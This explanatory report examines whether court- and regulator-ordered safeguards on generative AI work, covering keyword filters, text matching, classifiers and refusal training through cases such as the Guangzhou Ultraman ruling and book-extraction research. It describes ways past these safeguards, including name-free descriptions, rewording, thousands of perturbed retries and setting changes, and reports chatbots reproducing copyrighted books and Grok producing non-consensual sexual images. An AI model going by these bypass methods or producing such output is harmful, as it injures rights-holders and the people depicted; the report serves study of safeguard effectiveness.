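# Whether technical safeguards that courts and regulators order actually work

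## What have courts and regulators ordered, and when does a safeguard count as working?

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video in response to requests. Some of this output breaks the law, including copied song lyrics, pictures of copyrighted characters, and sexual images of real people who never agreed to them. In response, courts and regulators in China, Europe and the United States have ordered AI companies to install or keep safeguards. A safeguard is any technical measure meant to stop a model from producing, keeping or hiding something. Judges and legislators who require a safeguard assume that it can do what they expect, and engineers can test that assumption.

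Seven orders from 2024 to 2026 show how much they vary.

| Who | When | What the company must do | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou Internet Court, China | February 2024 | Stop users of an image generator from producing the superhero Ultraman | Requests and answers |
| US federal court, California | January 2025 | Anthropic: keep existing safeguards against reproducing song lyrics | Answers |
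| Munich Regional Court I, Germany | November 2025 | OpenAI: stop reproducing certain German song lyrics | The trained model and its answers |
| Amsterdam District Court, Netherlands | March 2026 | xAI: stop the chatbot Grok from undressing real people without consent and from producing child sexual abuse material | Answers, by any means |
| US Commerce Department | June 2026 | Anthropic: cut off foreign nationals from two models | Access to the whole model |
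| European Union | From August 2026 | Mark AI-generated content in machine-readable form | The finished output |
| European Union | From December 2026 | Keep off the market systems that foreseeably produce sexual images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, and lack adequate safeguards | Anywhere |

### Where a safeguard can sit

A language model is a long list of numbers called weights, which are random when training starts. A program feeds in text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), has the model predict each next token, and adjusts the weights to make the right token more probable. Image generators learn from captioned pictures. In a common design, the program covers a picture with random noise and adjusts the weights until the model can recover a picture that fits the caption. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples,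 so that it follows some instructions and refuses others.

After that the weights stay fixed. When a user types a request, the company's servers run it through the weights, get a probability for every possible next token, pick a token, add it to the text and repeat until the answer is complete. None of this uses the training data, so the company could delete the data after training without changing the answers.

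Some training material nonetheless stays in the weights in a form that users can extract, which is called memorisation. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, on the Munich lyrics case, distinguishes this from regurgitation, where the stored text appears in an answer. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* quotes the observation that the tokens of memorised text reach probabilities "often close to 100%". Small differences in these probabilities greatly change the chance of reproducing a whole passage, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token of a 200-token verse has a probability of 0.99, the model will produce the whole verse about 13 times in 100. At 0.5 per token, the chance is below one in 10<sup>60</sup>.

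A company can intervene at five places along this path. The earliest is before training begins, when it can leave material out of the training data. Once training is over, the weights already carry the influence of that material, as the Munich court acknowledged, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*. Deciding what to leave out can also be hard. The Californian court refused music publishers a wider injunction against training on their lyrics. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that the injunction would have covered hundreds of thousands of works, including future acquisitions, and left Anthropic no clear way to work out what it had to do.

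Safeguards can also change the model's weights. Developers can fine-tune a model to refuse certain requests, or try to make it behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, a technique called unlearning. A regulator can also order the whole model destroyed, as the US Federal Trade Commission has done with models built on unlawfully obtained data.

Safeguards can sit in two more places, both outside the model on the company's servers. A filter can inspect the request before it reaches the model, or the answer before it reaches the user. The simplest kind is a keyword filter, a list of words or phrases that trigger a refusal. A classifier is a second model that judges whether a request or answer is prohibited. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, depended on classifiers. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes it as the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small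 group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. The difference was that Fable 5 had classifiers that diverted requests touching cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model.

The last safeguard is a mark on the output, such as a watermark or provenance metadata. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in generated content that a detector can find. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records how the file was made. A mark lets somebody else recognise the content as AI-generated if the mark is still there and somebody checks for it, but it prevents nothing by itself.

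Who can remove a safeguard depends largely on where it is. A company can change the filters on its own servers within hours, and its users cannot alter them. But when a developer releases an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and alter, the download doesn't include those filters. It includes only the safeguards built into the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can train them further, which may remove those safeguards.

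### What an order names, and how firmly it binds

A method order specifies the technical measure that the company must use, such as a keyword filter. A result order specifies the outcome and lets the company choose the measure. European judges argued over this difference before generative AI existed, in a case about kino.to, a website that offered films without permission. In 2011 a Vienna court ordered the internet provider UPC to block the site using two specific techniques, one based on the site's domain name and the other on its IP address. Wolters Kluwer's *CJEU in UPC Telekabel Wien* reports that the court thought these techniques were easy to get around but still the most effective available.

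The appeal court stopped specifying techniques and prohibited the outcome instead. JIPLP's *UPC Telekabel Wien, Case C-314/12* (2014) explains that under such an order the provider chooses its measures, and enforcement proceedings later examine whether it took all reasonable ones. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2014) accepted such orders on two conditions. The measures must not needlessly cut users off from lawful information, and they must prevent unauthorised access, or at least make it difficult and seriously discourage people from trying.

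AI orders also range from prohibiting an outcome to prescribing a method. The Amsterdam order against xAI prohibits an outcome. The Guangzhou order does the same in substance. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) summarises it as a duty to adopt technical measures that prevent users from generating infringing content. The Californian order is closer to prescribing a method, because it holds Anthropic to safeguards that the company had already built. The EU's marking duty combines the two approaches. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes a requirement to mark outputs in a machine-readable format, which fixes the kind of measure but leaves the technique open.

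Orders differ in legal force as well as wording. A judgment binds the parties before the court, but it may be provisional. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) dates the Munich ruling to 11 November 2025. That ruling came from a court of first instance, and OpenAI announced that it would appeal. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) is also provisional, but it took effect at once, with penalties of €100,000 a day for each defendant up to €10 million. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a broader order that would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, as Stan (2026) reported in *Stop calling it safe*. The request is not binding until a judge grants it.

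The Californian order began as a settlement between the publishers and Anthropic, which Judge Eumi Lee approved, according to PPC Land's *Concord Music and Anthropic reach partial agreement in copyright infringement case*. The agreement disposed of the publishers' request for an injunction on Claude's outputs, so the judge did not have to decide whether the safeguards were effective. Universal Music Group, one of the publishers, read too much into the approval in welcoming it as "effectively acknowledging the merits" of its claims, in a statement that appears in Music Business Worldwide's *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*.

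Agencies can act faster than courts and with less explanation. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department issued a directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez notes that the department has not published the directive or stated its legal basis.

Statutes apply to every company within their scope, including those that no one has sued. Minnesota bans "nudification" technology, and a federal judge denied xAI's request to block the ban (Law360, *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*). The EU added its own prohibition to the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The prohibited practices had to end by 2 December 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

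Technical standards supply the detail that statutes leave out. Under EU law, a company is presumed to comply if it follows a harmonised standard, which is one that the official European standards bodies have drawn up and the EU has published. A code of practice creates no such presumption, according to the recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the 2026 regulation. The EU is relying on codes of practice for the marking duty, so a company could follow the code faithfully and still have to show that its marks meet the statute. The Commission may set common rules if it finds a code inadequate.

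### Whom the safeguard has to stop

Some systems have failed even when ordinary users ask plainly for what they want. SUISA's *Munich AI ruling in summary* (2025) reports that very simple prompts were enough to make ChatGPT output complete lyrics of well-known songs. Other users reword a request after a refusal. HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies* reports that slightly different keywords got past the Guangzhou defendant's keyword filter and still produced Ultraman.

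A safeguard's failure rate means little unless we also know how many times people try to get past it. If a safeguard lets through one prohibited request in a hundred, someone who tries a hundred times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Real attempts are not independent. People learn from each refusal, which raises their odds, while a company that watches for repeated attempts and closes accounts lowers them.

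People who can alter the model are the hardest to stop, and downloading an open-weight model is only one way to gain that ability. *China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a second Ultraman case, in Hangzhou, over users who trained infringing LoRA models. LoRA fine-tunes an existing model with little compute by adding a small set of extra weights. The court held the platform liable because it should have known what those users were doing and took no effective steps against it.

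Safeguards also harm people who have done nothing wrong. A false positive is lawful content or conduct that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks, and false positives can outnumber correct blocks when prohibited requests are rare. If a service receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them prohibited, a classifier that catches 99 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will stop 990 prohibited requests and block 9,990 lawful ones. The condition about lawful information in the kino.to case was meant to prevent this kind of harm. A report of how much a filter catches is incomplete unless it also covers false positives.

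Companies replace their models often, and a safeguard built into one model's weights does not automatically carry over to the next model. The Munich court's findings concerned GPT-4 and GPT-4o, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law*. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 eight months after the judgment. Anthropic's settlement addresses this problem by requiring the company to apply its safeguards to future models as well.

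### Reasonable care and resistance to attack

Security researchers judge a safeguard against an attacker with a specified level of knowledge, access and effort. The safeguard fails if that attacker can reliably get through, however many ordinary requests it blocks. Courts more often ask whether the company took reasonable care, and a company can pass that test without any technical barrier. In November 2025 a Shanghai court cleared an AI platform whose user had infringed copyright, because the platform had a complaint mechanism and intellectual-property clauses in its user agreements. Li and colleagues conclude from the Chinese cases that platforms have no general duty to review prompts in advance.

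The European Union tried to write part of the security view into law. Its 2026 prohibition covers systems intended to produce the banned sexual material, as well as systems that lack reasonable and adequate safeguards and for which that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". Recital 12 lists measures that could count, including data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, output controls and abuse detection, so a provider may act at any point where prevention is possible. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The assessment must account for foreseeable misuse, including circumvention, and providers must correct failures that they observe or that others report to them.

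That covers the ordinary user, the user who rewords a request and, probably, the one who persists, but not people who make a "significant technical modification" to the system. Neither the article nor the recital defines "significant", which matters a good deal because fine-tuning can be cheap. The two texts also differ slightly. The article refers to safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, while under the recital a sufficient reduction would be enough, though it gives no figure.

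The missing figure matters when a system produces millions of images. The Amsterdam judgment cites an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit organisation, that Grok generated about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days. A safeguard that stopped 99 per cent of them would look like a serious effort under a test of reasonable care, but it would still have let through about 30,000. The defendants' own arguments relied on both standards. They said that producing child sexual abuse material with Grok was impossible and also that nobody could guarantee full compliance, and the judge found these positions inconsistent.

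The same disagreement arose over the suspension of Anthropic's models. The US government acted on one demonstrated bypass of the safeguards, much as a security tester would. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models offered comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. Perez recounts that global access returned on 1 July 2026, after the company had trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Blocking that bypass was evidently enough to end the suspension, but it doesn't show how many others exist.

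## Does blocking keywords stop a model from producing what is banned?

A keyword filter blocks requests that contain the words on its list. The model can still produce the same output when a request uses different words, and many different words work with image generators. In the Guangzhou Ultraman case, the claimant proved this in court by entering a single name that the filter did not block.

### How the filter works and what it misses

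A program usually tidies the text of a request first, for instance by converting it to lowercase and removing stray punctuation. It then searches the text for each entry on the list. If it finds one, the service refuses the request without passing it to the model. Otherwise, the request goes through unchanged. The check costs almost nothing to run and doesn't need access to the model's weights, so the many companies that rent somebody else's model can use it too.

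The program compares only characters, so the entry "Ultraman" blocks "Ultraman Tiga" but not "Tiga", the name of one of the heroes in the Ultraman series. A chatbot company can also run the list on the chatbot's answers. Most pictures contain no text to search, so an image service that relies on keywords can check only the request.

An image generator instead uses a text encoder to convert the words of the request into numbers, and words with related meanings or uses tend to get similar numbers. These numbers steer the model towards a picture that fits. In training, captions for pictures of a famous character mentioned the character's name, costume, series and job. The model learned to associate all of these words with the character's appearance, so a user who leaves out the name can still use the others.

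In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (2024), He, Huang and colleagues found that the words "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Nintendo's Mario. They also wrote 100 descriptions of each of 50 characters, without names, and ranked them by how close their encodings were to that of the character's name. The closest descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters, and even the most distant produced 16.

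A longer list therefore helps only up to a point. To keep Mario out by keywords alone, a company would have to block "plumber".

### The Ultraman case

Tsuburaya Productions, the Japanese owner of Ultraman, had given Shanghai Character License Administrative Co. (SCLA) an exclusive licence in China. In late December 2023, SCLA found that a website was producing Ultraman pictures on request. The judgment calls the site "Tab" and does not name the company that ran it. That company sent its users' requests to another firm's model through a programming interface, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* (2024). It could therefore check the model's inputs and outputs, but it could not retrain the model.

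SCLA got its evidence with simple requests. *生成AIによる著作権侵害の一考察* (呉, 2025) lists requests for Ultraman, for Ultraman with long hair and for Ultraman as an illustration. The court compared ten of the resulting pictures with one version of the hero, Ultraman Tiga. Three were so close that they infringed the right of reproduction. The other seven kept some of the original design and added something new, such as features of another cartoon character, which the court treated as unauthorised adaptation.

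As soon as the company received the court papers, it removed the pictures and blocked "Ultraman" and every keyword containing that word, as Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* recounts from the English translation of the judgment. But related words such as "Tiga" still produced pictures of Ultraman. The Chinese names for Ultraman and Tiga share no written characters, so a filter that searches for one name cannot find the other.

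The company that SCLA sued argued that the firm behind the model was responsible. The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) disagreed, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover companies that offer a model through an interface. Those rules require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it and to correct the problem, for instance by further training. The company therefore had to control the output of a model it could not train.

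SCLA also wanted the company to delete the Ultraman material from its training data. The court refused because the company had not trained the model. The firm that had was not a party to the case, and Bird & Bird note that the court left open whether that firm was liable. The judgment did not bar it from supplying Ultraman pictures to other websites.

SCLA had asked for RMB 300,000 and received RMB 10,000 (about $1,400), including its expenses. It had not proved its own losses or the company's profits, so the court set the sum at its discretion. The court considered how famous Ultraman is, how few people the pictures had reached and what SCLA had spent on collecting evidence. The keyword filter also helped reduce the damages because it had had some effect, although it had not ended the infringement. The company was at fault for other reasons: it had no complaints procedure, did not warn users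 about other people's rights and did not label its pictures as AI-generated.

### What the court required

Lawyers who wrote about the case disagree about what the company had to do next. Ghosh (2024), in *Ultrainfringing*, writes that the court ordered the company to introduce filters. Bird & Bird mention "technical measures such as key words filters". If they are right, this was a method order, which is strange because the court had just found that a keyword filter was not enough.

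According to HFG, the order requires only "corresponding technical measures" and names no technique. Beijing East IP's *An AI Company Generated Ultraman Pictures Were Found Liable Of Copyright Infringement* (2024) and King & Wood Mallesons' *China’s First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* also describe a duty to achieve a result. The company chose keyword filtering itself, and the court discussed the filter as evidence of what the company had already tried. The later Hangzhou ruling on Ultraman used similar wording, "necessary measures", according to Chambers' summary.

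It is less clear how complete the result has to be. King & Wood Mallesons understand the court to mean that no Ultraman-related request may produce a substantially similar picture. Beijing East IP read it more narrowly, to mean that normal use of Ultraman-related words must not produce such pictures. Rouse's *The Guangzhou Internet Court Concludes First Instance Hearing* (2024) also ties the duty to normal use. The narrower reading fits better with the court's remark, quoted by Ghosh, that it would be "unwise to overburden service providers with duties".

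The difference matters when deciding whether the company has complied. "Tiga" falls within normal use, since any fan might type it. A long description of the costume, written to get past a filter, probably does not. On the broader reading, the company would have to stop that too, which a list of words could not do.

### Napster and the misspelled songs

American judges met the same problem more than twenty years earlier, in *A&M Records v. Napster*. Napster kept a central index of music files that users stored on their own computers and copied from one another. In March 2001, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ordered it to block the songs that the record companies identified. Napster searched the file names for those artists and songs, but users misspelled them and the music stayed available. Patel had foreseen this, and her order required both sides to look for variant spellings.

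Napster then switched to a filter that recognised recordings by their sound. This worked much better, but some listed songs still got through, and in July 2001 Judge Patel told Napster to stay offline until it had done everything possible to block every listed song. The appeal court upheld her order in 2002, noting that the strict standard was less onerous because it applied only to works the record companies had properly notified Napster about. Napster never reopened its file-sharing service.

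Software could recognize a recording by its sound because the recording was the same whatever the file was called. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) concludes that courts could impose a similar rule on generative AI, requiring a company to act once it knows of specific infringements, but that compliance would be much harder. A hosting service can compare an existing file with the original work, whereas an image generator has no file to compare until it has made the picture. The next picture of the same character will have a different pose, background and style. Software that compares new pictures with known ones can catch close copies, but those are only part of the problem.

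Courts can therefore borrow from the Napster case the duty to act on a specific complaint, which carries over well. The Guangzhou court criticised Tab for having no way to receive such complaints. Courts should be more careful about demanding near-total blocking, which was already too much for Napster, even though it had fixed recordings to compare. A model can draw a character in endless variations, so a judge who demanded near-total blocking would in practice be ordering the service to close.

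### China's minimum list

China also regulates the keyword list. In February 2024 its cybersecurity standards committee published security requirements for generative AI services. Under these, a provider's keyword library should have at least 10,000 entries. The current national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, also requires a keyword library.

The number is attractive mainly because an official can check it by counting the entries, without running the model. But an official can learn little from the count about what the model will produce. A library of 10,000 entries that includes "Ultraman" but omits "Tiga" fails in the same way as Tab's short list did, and adding another entry helps very little if users can describe what they want instead of naming it.

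The effect of a keyword list also depends on which subjects it covers. The 2024 text set minimum numbers of keywords for 17 risks, which concerned political and other prohibited content and discrimination. Copyright was in a different part of its catalogue of risks, so a company could have met the keyword minimums without listing any cartoon characters.

The Chinese regulators did not rely on keywords alone. The 2024 text mentions classifiers as well as keywords for checking what users type, and it separately requires providers to put test questions to the model. A minimum keyword list makes more sense as one simple layer among several than as proof that a service is safe.

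### What happened when researchers tested many characters

Ultraman was only one character on one website, but a study by He and colleagues tested 50 popular characters, including Batman, Elsa and Pikachu, mainly on open-weight generators. GPT-4V, a model that can interpret pictures, judged whether the right character had appeared, and was correct 82.5 per cent of the time.

Playground v2.5, the generator studied most closely, produced about 60 per cent of the characters when the request named them and about 48 per cent when it gave a 60-word description without the name. A filter that caught every name would therefore have let users generate about four-fifths as many characters. DALL·E 3, OpenAI's commercial generator at the time, refused requests by name, but some descriptions still produced the characters.

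Misspelling defeated Napster's first filter because people could still guess the song from a misspelled file name. It mostly failed here because these generators usually did not connect a misspelled name with the character. Misspellings are therefore a smaller problem for whoever maintains the keyword list, but a plain description of the character still gets around it.

The same researchers tried two other safeguards that don't change the model's weights. In prompt rewriting, a language model makes the user's request more generic before the image generator receives it. A negative prompt is an extra instruction about what to keep out of the picture. The table shows how many of the 50 characters Playground v2.5 produced, averaged over three runs.

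| Safeguard | Characters produced, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| None (request by name) | 30 |
| Negative prompt with the name and ten associated keywords | 21 |
| Prompt rewriting | 14 |
| Prompt rewriting and that negative prompt together | 4 |

With rewriting alone, nearly half of the characters still appeared, and one example suggests why. Asked for Mario, the language model removed the name but described a man with a bushy moustache, a red cap and blue overalls, the sort of description that no keyword list contains. Across the whole test, the rewritten requests that still produced the character contained more words closely associated with it than those that didn't.

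The combination did much better, and the pictures still matched the general idea of the request, such as a cartoon mouse, about as well as before. It was weaker on video, where the generator VideoFusion went from 28 characters to 11. The method also depends on knowing which character to exclude, and the researchers assumed that the service could find out. When they worked from descriptions and put the right name in the negative prompt, the number of characters fell by more than half. So the company still needs a list of protected characters, but it can use it to steer the picture as well as to refuse requests.

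These generators are now old. In March 2026, Hoag, Modas and colleagues tested 14 image generators, including models from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Runway, for *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026). They used 1,809 requests covering 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. Most of the researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns many such characters. On average, about 50 per cent of the requests that included a name produced a picture with recognisable protected material, compared with 27 to 28 per cent of those that did not.

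The averages hide large differences between companies. The three open-weight models refused no requests, and Stability AI's commercial models refused about 1 per cent. Two Amazon models and Runway's Gen-4 Image refused about 80 per cent of the requests that contained a name. Most of the named requests they accepted were for logos, and they refused nearly all named requests in the other four categories.

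At those three services, a user who typed the name got protected material about 15 to 20 per cent of the time, and a user who described the subject did about equally well. Blocking the names had apparently removed the advantage of knowing the name, which is roughly the most a name list can achieve. The three also refused a fair number of descriptions. Amazon's Titan Image G2 refused 29 per cent of the short ones and 42 per cent of the longer ones. A list of names could hardly have done that, so these companies probably also use classifiers on the request or the finished picture. Hoag and colleagues could not confirm this, because the services do not explain their refusals. They also could not turn the safeguards off to measure their effect.

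The percentages are also rough. The model that judged the pictures was right about only 68 per cent of a separate set of test images, and it tended to find protected material where there was none, so the true rates may be lower. The gap between named and described requests is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same model judged both.

Since no company can list every character in the world, the researchers expected the lists to favour famous ones. But refusals were only 1.2 times as common for well-known subjects as for lesser-known ones. A language model had picked the lesser-known subjects, so they were probably not very obscure. The result therefore offers little reassurance to a small studio whose character was not tested.

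### Lawful requests and casual users

Each word a company adds to its blocklist also blocks people who use that word for something else. "Tiga" means "three" in Indonesian and Malay, so on an international service, a filter that closed the gap in the Guangzhou case would refuse somebody who asked in either language for a picture of three cats. "Apple" is both a company and a fruit. Such double meanings may be one reason the three strictest services in the 2026 test refused at most 2 per cent of the requests for logos, although DALL·E 3 refused 24 per cent.

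HFG read the Guangzhou court's judgment as allowing users to keep using Ultraman-related words normally, provided that the pictures are not substantially similar to the protected works. On that reading, Tab's filter blocked too little, because it let "Tiga" through, and too much, because it refused everyone who typed "Ultraman", including users whose pictures would not have infringed anything.

Few tests measure whether a safeguard also blocks requests it should allow. Hoag and colleagues sent only requests aimed at protected material, so a service that refused everything would have looked perfect. *InGuard* (2026) includes requests that a good safeguard should allow. Its policy protects five characters, including Doraemon, a blue robot cat. A safeguard must block Doraemon but allow his friend Nobita, unrelated characters such as Luffy, and a "round blue robot animal without ears". A filter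 that blocks only the word "Doraemon" would easily pass that part of the test. It would do worse if the company also blocked the words people use to describe Doraemon, because the same words describe the permitted robot animal.

Defenders of crude filters can reasonably argue that most people don't try to get around them. These users type the name, get a refusal and move on, so a short list of blocked words may be enough for them. Some evidence supports this. The Guangzhou court accepted that Tab's filter had some effect, and in the 2026 test, services that rarely refused requests that used a name produced protected material from them far more often than strict services did. However, none of these studies measured how many real users give up after a refusal, and trying a second name takes only a few seconds.

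The reply is much weaker for accidental use, where people often expect a simple filter to help most. Someone who asks for a video-game plumber and gets Mario has typed nothing that a reasonable blocklist would contain. The results for described requests in both studies overstate how often this happens, because language models wrote those requests with a particular character in mind. But when it happens, the user may not recognise the character and may publish the picture in good faith. A company can catch that case only by checking the picture or by using a classifier to predict what the request will produce.

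## Do filters that read the whole request or answer work better?

They work better in one respect, because they can catch a copy that the user never asked for by name, which a list of blocked words cannot. A company can compare each answer with a store of protected text, use a classifier to judge what a request or answer means, or train the model to refuse. Commercial chatbots often combine these measures, but researchers who tested four of these chatbots in 2025 got thousands of words of a Harry Potter book out of each.

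### Matching answers against protected text

A matching filter needs a copy, or at least an index, of every text it protects. It cuts the model's answer into short overlapping runs of words and checks each run against that copy or index. When it finds a long enough match, it withholds the answer or makes the model continue differently. The index can be fairly small. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) fitted every ten-token sequence from 800 gigabytes of training text into 40.5 gigabytes.

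The minimum length for a match is hard to set. If it is too short, the filter blocks everyday phrases that happen to occur in a protected text, and if it is too long, the filter misses copies with small changes. For example, if every tenth word differs from the original, a filter that looks for ten identical words in a row finds nothing, although nine-tenths of the text is the same.

Models make such changes without any encouragement from the user. Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that checked each token before the model produced it and blocked any that would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. This prevented exact copies of ten tokens or more, but the models wrote close variants instead, with "&" in place of "and", a spelling mistake or different spacing. The filter blocked a single token at a time and left the memorised passage in the weights, so the model could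 return to the passage a word later. In unfiltered output, the researchers found up to twice as much memorised text when they counted near-copies as well as exact ones.

The researchers also tested a filter already in use, an option in GitHub's programming assistant, Copilot, that blocked suggestions sharing about 150 characters with public code. When they began a famous function from the video game Quake, Copilot correctly stopped. When they began the same function with French variable names, Copilot completed it with French names and the filter did not recognise it. A French programmer might well write code that way, so the filter could fail without anybody trying to get past it.

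That experiment is four years old, and a company can build a filter that tolerates small differences. But Ippolito and colleagues warn that their measure of near-copying missed some copies and flagged some text that a human reader might not call a copy. A filter that counts looser matches therefore blocks more lawful text. The right setting also depends on the kind of work. A minimum of 100 matching words may suit novels, but it would let through the chorus of almost any song.

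Even a perfect match shows only that two texts share the same words, not whether the user is a critic quoting two lines, has a licence, or wants a poem whose copyright has expired. The filter also cannot match a work that nobody has added to the collection, and it usually misses translations and summaries because they share few exact phrases with the original.

### Classifiers that judge meaning

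A developer trains a classifier on many examples labelled as permitted or prohibited. The classifier then scores each new request or answer, and the company blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. Because the classifier responds to meaning as well as exact words, it can catch a translated verse or a description of Mario that leaves out his name. It also works where there is no original to compare with, as with instructions for making a weapon.

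Classifiers tend to miss requests that look unlike their training examples. A recent case is the bypass that led to the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and Anthropic closed it by training a new classifier. Classifiers also cannot use facts that are missing from the text or image they check. A classifier may detect song lyrics, but it needs ownership records to distinguish a recent hit from an old folk song. It cannot determine from a photograph whether the person in it agreed to an edit.

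Outsiders cannot easily measure how good these classifiers are because, as Hoag and colleagues found, commercial services do not explain their refusals. The companies can test each layer separately, so a court that wants to know how much a classifier adds will usually have to get the figures from them.

The threshold determines how many lawful requests the classifier blocks, and this number can be very large. The earlier example of false positives assumed that one request in a thousand was prohibited. Suppose instead that a service receives 10 million requests and only one in 10,000 is prohibited, which makes 1,000. A classifier that detects 99 per cent of prohibited requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others will have these results:

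| | Requests | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Lawful | 9,999,000 | 99,990 | 9,899,010 |

About 99 of every 100 refusals go to people who asked for something lawful. To make wrong refusals no more common than correct ones, the company would need to cut its false-positive rate a hundredfold, to about 0.01 per cent. A judge who reads that a classifier is "99 per cent accurate" could easily miss how many of its refusals are wrong.

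A second classifier helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates, checked only the flagged requests, and made errors independently of the first, the two together would block about 980 prohibited requests and 1,000 lawful ones. Both would probably misclassify some of the same requests, such as a novelist's question about poisons, so the gain would be smaller. Running a slower, more thorough check on only the flagged requests still takes much less computation than running it on all 10 million.

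### Training the model to refuse

Developers can also fine-tune a model on prohibited requests paired with refusals. This adjusts the model's weights so that a refusal becomes the most probable answer to similar requests. This method requires no list of protected works, and the model can take the whole conversation into account. But further fine-tuning can undo the training.

Refusal training makes a model less likely to reproduce memorised text, but usually leaves the text in the weights. Refusal is also probabilistic, so a request that fails once may succeed after a small change in wording, and sometimes when repeated unchanged.

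Someone who keeps trying is therefore likely to succeed even against a safeguard ten times stronger than the one in the earlier example. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 63 per cent in 1,000 independent attempts (1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>) and more than 99.99 per cent in 10,000. To keep the chance below 1 per cent over 1,000 attempts, the company would have to reduce the failure rate to about one in 100,000. A test with a few hundred requests cannot detect a rate that low.

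### Four chatbots and thirteen books

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial chatbots against this kind of persistence. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract 13 books, 11 of them still under US copyright, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue. If it did, they kept asking for more.

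Gemini and Grok complied with the first request. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers repeated the request with small random changes, up to 10,000 times for each book. They then measured how much of the book each model had reproduced in the right order, counting only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their best-known result, for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

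| Model | Attempts to get past the first refusal | Share of the book | Longest passage | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

GPT-4.1 resisted longest. Its failure rate on the first request was about one in 5,000, although that estimate rests on a single success. A test report could have described this as 99.98 per cent effective. Once the model had started, it produced text from the first chapter and then refused to go on. But it sometimes accepted a request that it had refused shortly before. The 4 per cent also amounts to about 3,200 words, and the longest passage, at 821 words, is longer than most song lyrics.

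Claude stopped refusing sooner, and after that almost nothing blocked its output. The researchers recovered at least 94 per cent of four books from it, including George Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States. Claude produced the book over hundreds of separate answers, and a filter that checks each answer alone cannot detect how much text the user already has. A company could detect the pattern by counting the protected text sent to each account, and it could also look for thousands of nearly identical requests.

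Gemini had a filter against reciting copyrighted text, which interrupted some early runs by returning an empty answer with a link to an explanation. Ahmed and colleagues found that changing the settings and wording reduced these interruptions enough for them to continue. After the researchers had begun a book, Grok refused only once, at the 24th request to continue *1984*.

These results cannot be used to rank the four companies, because the researchers used different settings for each model, choosing those that extracted the most text. They also picked mostly books that another model was known to have memorised heavily, and in most experiments they recovered no more than 10 per cent of the book. None of the models could continue a novel published in July 2025, after their training had ended, which supports the conclusion that they had memorised the other passages. All four models are now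 several generations old. The procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers had warned the companies.

In one of the failed extractions, GPT-4.1 reproduced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count, but it retold the opening in different words, with the same characters and events in much the same order. A matching filter would have let that text through. A classifier might have caught it, but somebody would first have to decide whether the retelling was unlawful.

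### What Anthropic promised the music publishers

In the Californian lyrics case, the two sides agreed to keep a safeguard without agreeing how to measure it. Concord, Universal, ABKCO and related publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 over 500 songs and asked for an injunction a month later. The agreement that Judge Lee signed on 2 January 2025, Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025), defines the safeguards, which it calls "Guardrails", as measures by which Anthropic "asserts that it seeks to prevent infringing outputs". The publishers accepted that the measures existed but not that they worked. The definition covers matching, classifiers and refusal training, and the agreement doesn't specify which Anthropic used.

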